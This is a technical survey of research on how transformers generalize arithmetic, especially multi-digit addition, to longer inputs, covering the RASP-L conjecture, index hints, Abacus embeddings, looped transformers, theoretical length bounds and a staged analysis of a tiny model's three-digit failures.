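### Short programs and the RASP-L conjecture

Hattie Zhou and colleagues used hints to test a general conjecture about which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. They state it in terms of RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer can compute. Some RASP operations apply a function to each token separately, as the feed-forward part of a transformer does. Others compare each token with the earlier ones and average the values of those that meet a condition, as attention does. The language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

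RASP-L, for "learnable RASP", is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations a transformer could represent in principle but would have trouble learning. A program may compare two slot numbers or move to the next or previous slot, but it may not add or halve slot numbers. Variables are small integers.

According to the conjecture, a transformer that has nearly perfected a task at its training lengths is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program solves the task, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Hattie Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict results and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the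 program.

In one copying task, every token in the string was different, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. The current token shows where to read next. In another task, the string consisted of only two repeating tokens, and models failed on longer strings. Here the current token doesn't show where to read next, so the model would have to calculate a position number.

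Plain addition has the same difficulty. To find the matching digits, a program must locate the middle of the question and count from there, which requires arithmetic on token positions. Because the answer is usually written from the highest digit down, the program must also work out the carry into the highest column before writing any of the lower ones. Models trained on plain addition did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than their training examples.

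Untrained positions can't explain that failure. The models used learned absolute position embeddings, but the researchers packed several problems into each training input and shifted it by a random amount, so every position received training.

With index hints, a program can pair up digits by matching symbols instead of calculating their positions. Reversing the answer makes the carry easy too, as in the steps above. Hints also make it possible to write a RASP-L program for the ordinary order, but it is much longer. To get the carry into a column, the program has to find the nearest lower column whose digits don't add up to 9 and check whether they add up to 10 or more.

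Hattie Zhou and colleagues tested both digit orders on two kinds of fifty-digit sum, training 20 models for each training length. The "easy" sums used random numbers, while the "hard" ones had a carry running from the units all the way to the top digit, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. On easy sums, index hints allowed models to generalize with either order. On hard sums, most of the reversed-order models became perfect at fifty digits once the training length exceeded 40, while the ordinary-order models did not generalize at all.

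The ordinary-order models had probably learned the shortcut of working out each carry from nearby columns, which is enough for almost all random training sums. By the column rules, only about one in 700 million random forty-digit sums has a carry that passes through ten columns in a row. When the researchers instead chose the carry-chain lengths in the training sums uniformly, making long chains common, ordinary-order models generalized even to hard sums. The architecture and format were the same, so the original training data were at least part of the cause of the earlier failures. This is the best evidence for the conjecture's third condition.

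One weakness of the conjecture, which Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, is that RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so it is largely unclear how to show that a task has no RASP-L program. The conjecture also sets no cut-off for a "short" program. Ordinary-order addition with hints, for example, has a program of middling length, and whether models generalized on it depended on the data.

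### From forty digits to a hundred

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed numbers, the FIRE position code, and randomized positions. Randomizing positions means drawing slot numbers in increasing order from a range larger than any test would need, so training covers large slot numbers and irregular gaps between them. The main model had six layers and 25 million parameters, and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs scored over 98% on hundred-digit sums, the longest extension for addition that the researchers knew of at the time. However, when Cho and colleagues later used index hints as a baseline, the baseline failed from 70 digits onward.

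The ablations are more informative than the headline score. Without hints, models with FIRE or no position code did poorly with every random seed, even on forty-digit sums, which were in their training range. So at this scale the hints helped the models learn the task itself, as well as handle unfamiliar lengths. Models with rotary codes and no hints were moderately accurate at forty digits and failed beyond that.

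With index hints but other position codes, accuracy fell visibly after 60 digits. FIRE with the ordinary digit order also declined after 60. Randomized positions improved FIRE considerably but greatly worsened KerpleLog, a relative code that lowers attention with the logarithm of distance. A technique that reduces the failure under one code can therefore increase it under another, so it is hard to credit any single ingredient.

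The researchers also tried replacing the hints by writing the digits of each column side by side, so that a sum began with the two units digits, then the two tens digits, and so on. Models trained on ten digits still failed at eleven, because they still had to find the right pair for each answer digit. Their errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

Training on longer sums extended the length models could handle more than proportionally. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not get beyond 10, those trained on 20 reached 25, those trained on 30 reached 45, and those trained on 40 reached 100. Model size mattered much less. With FIRE, a model with 268 million parameters did worse than the one with 25 million, and a model with 5 million reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite a similar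 finding by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) that models with up to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but had some success at 60 digits after training on 30.

### Runs that differ only by chance

The 98% score came from the best of ten runs that differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached nearly zero training loss, but two had close to zero accuracy on hundred-digit sums.

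The order of the data matters as well. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained 15 models from three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Models that started from the same weights could still differ widely in accuracy on long sums, although some initial weights gave good results with nearly any data order. That accuracy also fluctuated within a run. With some position codes, it rose suddenly late in training while accuracy at the trained lengths stayed the same. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, made success slightly more likely but did not remove the variation.

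Ten runs are too few to show whether the outcomes fall into separate clusters, as they did on a milder test in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. That paper trained 200 models at each of several sizes on reversed addition with index hints and rotary position encodings, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the six-layer models. Above that minimum, larger models gradually became more likely to be in the successful cluster. A researcher who trained one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump at some size and wrongly conclude that addition first becomes possible there.

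When runs with the same training data agree on short sums but disagree on long ones, they have learned different functions, so one run's success or failure on long sums doesn't characterize the architecture. If one run in five succeeds, three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and at least one of ten runs will succeed about 89% of the time. A good best-of-ten score therefore shows that training can find a good solution, but not how often it does.

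It's less clear that the runs use different methods. Two networks could add forty-digit numbers in much the same way and differ only in how well their attention stays on the right marker in a longer text. The errors are partial evidence. Excluding the two failed runs, over 90% of the FIRE models' wrong hundred-digit answers had just one wrong digit, and the errors were spread over all positions. Models with other codes often stopped too early because they misjudged where the sum began or ended.

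A general procedure that occasionally slips would produce answers with one wrong digit in a hundred. But if the slips are independent, overall accuracy must be above about 82% for more than 90% of wrong answers to contain a single error. At 50% accuracy, only about 69% would. The pooled figure doesn't show error counts for individual runs, so it can't establish whether the runs with middling accuracy fit this pattern. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues also found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry, and concluded that carries are not a major obstacle. That seems right for random sums, but it doesn't cover the long carry chains on which Hattie Zhou's ordinary-order models failed.

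### What theorems guarantee

Ten runs can agree on every short sum and then diverge on longer ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some tasks and under an idealized form of learning, there is a length at which agreement becomes permanent. For each length n, their learner considers the transformers that match the task perfectly on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens and picks one that is close to the simplest. Their measure of simplicity depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone makes distant tokens attend to each other.

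For tasks in a certain class, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n tokens whenever n exceeds some threshold N₀. In the proof, the simplicity measure leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

The class contains tasks that one fixed procedure can do at every length, using position only to look back a bounded distance or to follow a repeating pattern such as odd and even slots. It includes everything expressible in C-RASP, a precisely defined relative of RASP-L whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues tested C-RASP on 17 simple formal languages, training transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and testing them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalized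 on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs and failed on the four they proved have none. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive framework known.

Ordinary addition is outside the class. For any task in the class, if the input is split in half, a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can carry everything the second half needs from the first. Suppose a long sum is split this way, with the whole first operand in the first half. The answer depends on every digit of that operand, and specifying n digits takes about 3.3n bits, which is more than the message can hold when the numbers are long enough.

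This means that the idealized learner needs ever more complex networks as the numbers grow, and that it will fail when the test length is far enough beyond the training length. It does not prove that a trained transformer must fail at eleven digits. The theorem covers only transformers with absolute position codes or no position codes, so it does not apply to the FIRE models. It also assumes a fixed alphabet, so it does not apply to addition with hints at unlimited length, which needs a new marker for every new column. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that gives similar guarantees when the vocabulary grows.

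Huang and colleagues give no way to calculate N₀. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first numerical bounds, for certain one- and two-layer transformers. In the cases it covers, a model generalizes once its internal behaviour on short training inputs can reproduce its behaviour on longer ones.

Yang and colleagues prove that no computable length bound works for every C-RASP program, even among programs of depth two, where one count depends on another. They turn any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution. With a computable bound, one could decide whether any such system has a solution by testing all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every system. The result concerns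 the worst case over all programs, so a particular task may still have a modest threshold.

Limiting numerical precision makes a bound possible. Yang and colleagues show that for fixed-precision transformers, training lengths exponential in the size of the program are enough and sometimes necessary. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn proved a similar result in terms of network size in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). If two fixed-precision transformers without position codes agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. Such a pair of networks behaves like a machine that moves through a limited number of states and never returns to one it has left. Any long string on which they disagree therefore contains tokens that don't change the state, and removing those tokens leaves a short string on which they also disagree.

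Even this gives little assurance about addition. For a six-layer network and an alphabet of ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign, the smaller of the two formulas for C gives 18,564 tokens if its precision-dependent constant is only 1. The networks would have to agree on every string up to that length, not just on a random sample of sums. More fundamentally, a machine with a limited number of states can't store an operand of unlimited length, so no network of this kind can add correctly at every length, and a trained model has no perfect adder to match.

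## Abacus embeddings and repeated layers

Index hints mark which digits share a column by adding letters to the text, which roughly doubles the length of the answer. The position code can carry the same information without extra text. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built such a code, called Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Models trained with it on sums of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers. The researchers reduced the remaining errors by changing how the layers work, so the paper also offers some evidence about what still goes wrong once a model can line up its digits.

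### Counting digits within each number

An Abacus embedding is a learned vector that depends on a digit's position within its own number. The first digit of every number gets vector 1, the second gets vector 2, and so on. McLeish and colleagues write the operands and the sum with the units digit first, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes "356+94=207". The units digits 3, 9 and 2 then share vector 1, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 share vector 2. The method depends on this reversal because, in ordinary order, the hundreds digit of 653 would share vector 1 with the tens digit of 49.

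Position coupling also numbers digits by place value, but Cho and colleagues use it with their padded format, "653+049=2070", which reverses only the answer. The position numbers therefore run in one direction through the operands and in the other through the answer. Abacus embeddings need no padding, but without it the network has to treat missing digits as zeros and work out where the answer ends. When it writes the hundreds digit of 653 + 49, for example, only one operand digit has code 3.

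McLeish and colleagues start the count at a random number between 1 and 100 during training so that longer sums don't use untrained codes. If the count starts at 58, every units digit gets code 58 and every tens digit gets 59. In testing, the count always starts at 1. Training on sums of up to 20 digits therefore covers codes up to 119, plus 120 when there is a final carry.

So a hundred-digit test contains no unfamiliar codes. Every pair of neighbouring codes has also occurred in training, and reversed addition never needs more than two neighbouring columns at a time. A network could pass this test with a separate rule for each of its 120 codes, because the random starts give each rule its own training examples. A single rule for all the codes would be simpler, but the scores don't show whether the models learned one.

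### From 20 digits to 120

The main models are 16-layer decoders. Each was trained from random initial weights on 20 million sums, with every combination of operand lengths up to 20 digits equally common, and training took one day on a single graphics card. McLeish and colleagues report the mean of three runs, which is a stricter standard than that used for the earlier 98% result with index hints, the best of ten runs. They also tested operands of unequal length.

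With Abacus embeddings, accuracy on hundred-digit sums reached 99%. In a separate test, five models trained on up to 20 digits consistently scored 95% or more on sums of up to 120 digits. The random starts in this test ran up to 101, which is just enough to cover the codes needed to add 120-digit numbers: codes up to 120, plus code 121 for a final carry.

The number of trained codes therefore limits the length of the numbers these models can handle. With starts up to 175, models trained on 30 digits handled up to about 204 digits, or 6.8 times their training length. The models had trouble with the highest codes, which rarely occur in training. Code 214, for example, appears in an operand only when a 40-digit number gets the highest possible start.

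### Errors that remain after alignment

Standard models with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums with operands longer than any in training, up to 100 digits. Two changes to the layers raised this to 99.1%.

Input injection adds the original token vectors to the input of every layer instead of only the first. Looping applies the same layers repeatedly, as in the universal transformers of Jelassi and colleagues. McLeish and colleagues kept the total at 16 layer applications and varied how many layers were distinct. A model with 16 distinct layers has 122 million parameters, one that runs eight layers twice has 64 million, and one that runs a single layer 16 times has 12 million. The model that runs eight layers twice did best, making half as many errors as the model with 16 distinct layers and input injection.

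The longer operand in these tests has about 70 digits on average. If errors in different digits were independent, an accuracy of 92.9% would mean about one wrong digit in a thousand, and 99.1% about one in eight thousand. Both kinds of model receive the same codes, so the errors that the new layers removed weren't caused by missing column information in the input.

The accuracy figures don't show whether those errors were all slips in summing or carrying, or whether some were failures to find the right digits. The second is possible because input injection also supplies the Abacus codes again at every layer, which may keep information about place value from fading on its way through the network.

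A simpler task tests alignment without requiring sums or carries. The model receives two binary strings, at most one of which contains a 1, and must write a string as long as the longer input, with any 1 in its original place. Given 001 and 00000, it should write 00100. Abacus embeddings helped a great deal here too, but accuracy was lower than in addition, mostly because models wrote one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that repeating the same token causes these errors. Long runs of one digit are rare in random sums, so such errors probably matter less in addition, but they show that a model can align digits and still write an answer of the wrong length.

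Looping also helps models that lack Abacus embeddings. Among models trained on 40-digit sums with FIRE or with no position code, the looped ones did best on longer sums, with about a tenth of the parameters.

### Sorting longer numbers and longer lists

If Abacus embeddings help because they mark a digit's place in its number, they should help with longer numbers but not with longer lists of numbers. This can be tested with the eight-layer models that McLeish and colleagues trained to sort. Each number in a list is labeled with a letter, and the model must write the letters in ascending order of their numbers. The training lists had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. The table gives the percentage of lists that the models sorted without error.

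| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
| Up to 20 numbers of up to 20 digits | 14.7 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Abacus embeddings do better than FIRE on longer numbers and worse on longer lists. This makes sense because, in reversed format, the code for a number's last digit gives the number's length, and the longer of two numbers is larger. But the codes don't distinguish the third number in a list from the seventeenth.

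The last column is more informative because the models in the Abacus column have no other position code, so their poor score on long lists could simply come from lacking FIRE. When a model has both codes, its accuracy on longer numbers is 12 points higher than with FIRE alone, while its accuracy on longer lists barely changes, so the benefit of adding Abacus is specific to longer numbers.

The changes to the layers were less successful. On the hardest lists, with both codes, a standard transformer sorted 4.5% correctly, one with input injection 3.8%, and a looped one 2.6%. When the task was only to find the smallest number, the looped transformer did best at 68.5%, followed by the one with input injection at 60.1% and the standard one at 49.7%. Even if looping helps with addition, it doesn't reduce errors on long inputs in every task.

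### Whether the models had lost track of positions

McLeish and colleagues write that transformers' poor performance on arithmetic "seems to stem in large part" from an inability to keep track of each digit's exact position. The sorting results support this, as does the gap between Abacus embeddings and other positional encodings on addition. FIRE models became much better at long sums when they also had Abacus embeddings.

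The missing information is better described as place value than as "exact position", since the absolute-code models of Jelassi and colleagues had each digit's exact slot but not its place value, and still failed at six digits. Abacus embeddings supply place values in advance for reversed numbers, so their success doesn't show that a network has learned to work them out for itself.

Supplying the position information is also not enough by itself. McLeish and colleagues tried index hints in their own set-up and got results similar to those of Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, whose models trained on 20 digits had reached only 25. One difference is that with index hints the network must first copy each hint to the digit beside it, whereas an Abacus embedding is part of the digit's vector from the start.

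Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report a less favourable result in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on sums of up to 20 digits, with and without an Abacus-style code. The code raised accuracy from 76.1% to 91.8% at the trained lengths, from zero to 72.9% at one or two digits more, and from zero to 34.2% at three or four digits more. They conclude that the code aligns digits but provides no procedure for carrying, and they attribute the remaining gap to the lack of that procedure.

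The gap is too large to be explained by independent errors, which would have lowered a model's accuracy from 73% to about 71% over those two extra digits. But it isn't clear that carrying caused it. If the training didn't use random starts, the codes for the 21st to 24th digits would have been untrained, and the failure would again be one of position. McLeish and colleagues' models had no built-in procedure for carrying either, yet they kept adding correctly for another hundred digits. What a pretrained model learned from ordinary text, where numbers start with their highest digit, may also interfere.

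### Loops that grow with the sum

McLeish and colleagues' models always loop the same number of times. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of loops grow with the length of the problem, so a longer sum gets more computation. Their models have no positional encoding and produce the whole answer at once, after the last loop.

Binary addition shows why repeating layers could work. It can be done in rounds that all follow the same rule: add each column without carrying, write the carries as a second number shifted one place to the left, and use these two numbers as the inputs to the next round. For 011 + 001, which is 3 + 1, the first round gives 010 with shifted carries 010. The second gives 000 with shifted carries 100, and the third gives 100 with no carries, which is 4. Adding two n-digit numbers takes at most n + 1 rounds.

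Fan and colleagues trained the models without these intermediate results, supplying only the final answer and the number of loops, which they set equal to the number of digits. The same layers had to finish a nine-digit sum in nine loops and a ten-digit sum in ten, which should favour a step that works at any length. Models trained on fewer than 20 digits, with digits in the ordinary order, were almost perfect at about ten digits beyond the training range. A model with a fixed 20 loops did less well, and removing input injection made addition visibly worse. In the main tests the researchers also supplied the number of loops, but choosing the loop at which the model was most confident worked too.

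The loop count is a substantial hint about how the work should grow with length, but it doesn't make success reliable. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, repeated this kind of training on binary addition with 32 random seeds per method. Some runs could add much longer numbers, and others failed just beyond the training lengths, much as Yongchao Zhou's models had. With one loop per digit, mean accuracy over lengths from 20 to 60 was 22.1%.

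That score is generous because it counts a sum as correct if any number of loops up to n + 2 gives the right answer. When the model had to use the prescribed number, accuracy was about 14%. Kuo and colleagues attribute the variation to the fixed link between length and loop count in training. Randomly varying the count by up to five loops raised the generous score to 30.9% and made runs more alike. The best method learned a distribution of loop counts from the model's losses and reached 45.0%. On a copying task, the same method made runs agree more but lowered their accuracy, so runs that agree may have learned a poor solution.

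These failures don't come from a limit on what looped transformers can represent. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, and used it to construct a universal transformer that adds numbers of any length without writing intermediate steps. Training only on questions and answers may still not find such weights. Training on the program's intermediate states is sometimes enough, and when it isn't, the type of positional encoding can be the cause.

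Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. In a task made of successive swaps, *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that a looped model solved 90.6% of sequences of 11 to 19 swaps, compared with 28.1% for a fixed-depth model. At 20 to 40 swaps, the looped model's accuracy fell to 4.6%. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined the internals of looped models that follow links in a knowledge graph. The models were trained on up to 12 steps, and their attention kept advancing in the same way beyond that. Replacing the internal state that marks the current step cut accuracy at step 14 to 9.4%. This is good evidence that these models reuse one operation, but it doesn't show that the addition models do.

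### Perfect scores on bracketed expressions

The strongest claim for repeated layers is "perfect length generalization in tiny transformers", from the title of *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The paper's models have 280 to 4,416 parameters and evaluate three kinds of fully bracketed expressions: arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, true-or-false logic, and nested operations on lists, such as taking a maximum.

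On each pass, the model replaces the most deeply nested bracketed expressions with their values, so ((2 + 3) × 4) becomes (5 × 4) and then 0, the last digit of 20. It stops when no brackets remain. It was trained on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, labelled with their final values. It solved all 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had over 41,000 tokens. All 10 random seeds succeeded on arithmetic, and 9 out of 10 succeeded on each of the other tasks.

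Ito and colleagues built much of this procedure into the architecture. The position code counts brackets, attention stays within one innermost bracket at a time, and the stopping rule is fixed. The network has to learn which symbols open and close a level, which symbols to combine, and a small table of results. In the arithmetic task, that table has 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and one of two operations. A column of addition has the same number of cases.

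Looping alone didn't produce these results. Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same expressions and gave them the correct number of loops. Few learned the arithmetic task. Those that did had high accuracy at two levels but only 10% to 23% at three, where guessing would give 10%.

The perfect scores don't extend to the sums in the other experiments. Each bracket depends only on its own contents, and arithmetic that keeps only the last digit has no carries. Ito and colleagues say their model "does not directly support" long addition with carries.

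## A two-digit addition model that fails three-digit sums in stages

One column of addition has 200 cases, and two-digit sums already contain all of them. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (OOD means out-of-distribution), Shintani (2026) trained a very small transformer on every two-digit sum and investigated why it could not add three-digit numbers. Shintani fixed one kind of error with extra training data, checked which errors remained, and fixed those next.

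The work is a single-author preprint, and its models are tiny even for this field. The first models have one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers, and the later ones have two layers and vectors of 32. The sums are zero-padded and written in ordinary digit order, as in "49+07=056".

### Every column rule in the training data

The training set contains all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Each pair of tens digits occurs 100 times, 55 without a carry from the units and 45 with one. If the model fails on three-digit sums, the reason cannot be that the training data left out a combination of digits and carry, such as 7 + 8 with an incoming carry.

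The usual test, holding back a random fifth of the two-digit sums, would reveal little here. Shintani wrote a simple program that collects the digit-and-carry cases from the other four fifths and assembles answers from them, and it got every held-out sum right. When Shintani instead held out every sum with certain pairs of units digits, the program got none of them right.

The design has two other gaps. The data contain every case, but the model may not have learned them all, since even the best version gets only 92.0% of the two-digit sums right after training on every one of them. The 200 cases also assume that the incoming carry is known, but a model that writes the highest digit first has to work it out. In 372 + 628 = 1000, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns whose digits add to nine, whereas a carry in a two-digit sum passes through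 at most one such column.

### The same sums with extra zeros

The first test changes only the layout, adding a leading zero to each number, so "49+07=056" becomes "049+007=0056". Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 0.08%. In the new layout, the eighth slot holds the equals sign instead of the tens digit of the answer, and the last three slots never held a digit in training.

Shintani compared six versions of the model, three of which used simplified forms of published position codes. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last column covers sums of true three-digit numbers with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320.

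| Position code | Two-digit layout | Same sums, three-digit layout | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 92.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Absolute, trained on both layouts | 58.9 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Coupled by place value | 79.9 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Abacus-like | 42.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Relative, based on symmetry | 74.8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| None | 9.4 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Only training on the new layout helped much. But that training set included the same 10,000 sums in the three-digit layout, so the 44.3% is accuracy on examples the model had already seen. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on the old layout by a third.

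*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes interpreting such trade-offs by training a failing model on a small sample of the difficult examples. If the model recovers, the original training data were probably at fault. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the model. If its performance on the original test gets worse, the two kinds of data may conflict. Shintani's two layouts agree on every sum, so it seems more likely that a network this small has trouble fitting both than that the data conflict.

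Larger models are sensitive to layout too. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, trained encoders with relative position codes on sums of up to five digits, padded to leave room for fifty digits. The models could add much longer numbers, but accuracy dropped abruptly at fifty digits. At that length no padding was left between the operands, and the models had learned to rely on it because every training example had it.

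### A hundreds slot that marks a carry

The next experiments start from a model with coupled position numbers trained on both layouts. It still gets almost every three-digit sum wrong, and Shintani traced much of the problem to the hundreds digit of the answer.

In every training sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't, because the operands have no hundreds digits. A model can therefore fit the data by writing only the carry in the hundreds place. Such a model would write 0 there for 241 + 320 = 561 and 1 for 289 + 173 = 462. The truncated sums that Xu and colleagues found had a carry in the leading place for the same reason.

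Shintani tested this with logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. If one output's logit is higher than another's by m, the model assigns it e^m times the probability. On three sets of test sums, the carry marker's logit was higher than the correct hundreds digit's by 99 to 288 on average, so the correct digit had almost no probability. After training on sums aimed at this error, the correct digit's logit was higher by 30 to 110 on average.

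The extra training, rather than the content of the new sums, could have caused that reversal. Shintani therefore trained a matched control on the same amount of extra data, made up of repeats of sums already in the training set. The control still favoured the carry marker, by 102 to 336.

Accuracy alone would have been much harder to interpret. On sums with a carry into the thousands, exact match rose from 0.7% to 2.5% with the targeted sums, but it also rose to 1.2% with the repeats, so about a quarter of this small gain did not come from the content of the new examples.

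Repeating examples could not have separated the two rules, because the carry marker and the true hundreds digit are identical in all 10,000 sums. In a related result, Henry and colleagues prove that, for their fixed-precision transformers, making training examples longer can be exponentially more effective than adding more of them when the examples are barely long enough to reveal a difference between two behaviours.

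The control does not rule out that random three-digit sums might have worked just as well. The targeted examples must have included three-digit numbers, because a sum can only distinguish a carry marker from a hundreds digit if at least one operand has a nonzero hundreds digit. A control using random three-digit sums would show whether targeting the carry marker in particular helps. Scores after this point also no longer strictly measure length generalization, since the model has trained on numbers of the test length.

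Attention patterns fit the carry-marker account. The targeted training reduced the share of attention to the lower digits from 64–70% to 35–44%. But Shintani did not trace the full circuit, so the evidence for the marker comes from outputs, logits and attention.

Sabbaghi and colleagues found a similar false rule in absolute-code models. They took sums of up to five digits and shifted them left by appending zeros, so that every slot held varying digits at some point in training. The models got over 99.9% of new shifted sums right but failed on full ten-digit sums, mostly in the units digit. In the shifted sums, the units digit was zero whenever a slot beyond the fifth held a nonzero digit, and the models apparently learned this pattern.

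### Correct upper digits with wrong lower ones

After the carry repair, the model got the first two digits of the four-digit answer right in 30% to 69% of three-digit sums, depending on the type of sum. It got the whole answer right in only 2.5% to 4.5%. Even when the first two digits were correct, the last two were both correct only 5% to 8% of the time. For example, the model might answer 289 + 173 with 0435 instead of 0462.

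Shintani then gave a carry-repaired model one of four equal-sized sets of extra examples. The table shows the resulting exact-match accuracy in per cent on the three types of sum.

| Extra examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Upper digits only | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Lower digits only | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
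| Lower digits after correct upper digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

Training on the upper digits added almost nothing, and training on the lower digits helped most when they followed the correct upper digits. In the two-layer model, the set with lower digits after correct upper digits again did best, at 72% to 75%. It beat the set with only lower digits in all five runs on every type of sum.

These comparisons are more informative than the one with repeats because each set reflects a different diagnosis of the failure. Sabbaghi and colleagues used a similar design to study long carries. They trained three models on 100,000 sums each, varying only the share of sums in which a carry passes through several columns. On forty-digit sums, the model trained on half ordinary sums and half sums balanced by carry length did best for most carry lengths.

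The model at the end of Shintani's carry experiment scored at most 4.5%, while the control in the table scores 31% to 42%. Accuracy rose far more between the two experiments than it did from the carry repair, and the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

Shintani interprets this as a failure of recomposition, in which the model has the right upper digits but cannot attach the right lower digits to them. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes something similar in other small arithmetic transformers. These models often learn the higher digits before the lower ones, or learn several skills at once, and on unfamiliar inputs they can combine parts of different learned behaviours inconsistently.

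A simpler explanation is also possible: the lower digits may go wrong only because the text before them is unusual. The model writes the tens digit directly after the hundreds digit, which was always 0 or 1 in the two-digit sums and can now be any digit. The most successful examples include this kind of text, so their success fits both explanations.

### Errors in the tens digit

Among the two-layer model's remaining errors in which the upper digits were correct, 95% to 97% had only the tens digit wrong. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Shintani made a set of examples to target this pattern and compared it with a matched control. On the hardest sums, those with a carry into the thousands, accuracy was 82.2% with the targeted set and 66.4% with the control, and the targeted set gave higher accuracy in nine of ten runs.

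Training on a second set of tens-focused examples gave 76.7% accuracy on the same sums. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, it gave 85.8%, marginally above the first set's 85.5%. Practice on the tens digit clearly helps, but the evidence for a specific error of direction is weaker.

Random wrong digits would produce the same pattern. Under the column rules, the correct tens digit averages about 6.1 when the column produces no carry and 2.8 when it does. A random wrong digit would therefore be about 1.8 too low on average without a carry and 1.9 too high with one. The control's measured averages were 2.1 too low and 1.3 too high, so the direction of the errors alone is not evidence of a particular faulty rule.

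The four stages follow the order in which Shintani made the repairs, not phases that the model passes through in training. Shintani didn't test another order, so it is unclear whether the carry marker has to be removed before practice on the lower digits can help. The change from one layer to two also makes the early and late stages harder to compare.

### Why coupled positions did not help here

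The coupled version got none of the padded two-digit sums right, although Cho and colleagues used coupled positions to generalize from 30-digit training sums to 200-digit test sums. Given the correct preceding text, it predicted 33% of single tokens correctly, compared with 20% for the absolute version. But if that measure covers only the digits of the answer, a model that always wrote 0 would score about 43%.

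The two results may be compatible because the training data were so different. Shintani's coupled model saw one fixed layout. Cho and colleagues chose the number of digits in each operand at random, from one up to the maximum, and began the position numbers at a random value. A number that marked the hundreds in one sum could mark the units in the next, so a carry marker tied to that number would have produced wrong answers during training. With one layout and fixed numbering, nothing in the data works against it. (Shintani does not state whether the coupled version used random starting numbers. If it did not, the longer layout also needed a position number that training had never used.)

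This explanation is an interpretation, since neither study varied the number of layouts while keeping everything else the same. The follow-up to position coupling, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), gives it some indirect support. Its models add several numbers while writing out running totals, and those trained on a wider range of lengths and counts could handle larger problems. But even its narrowest training set covered one to seven digits, so it too provides little evidence about a model trained on only one length.

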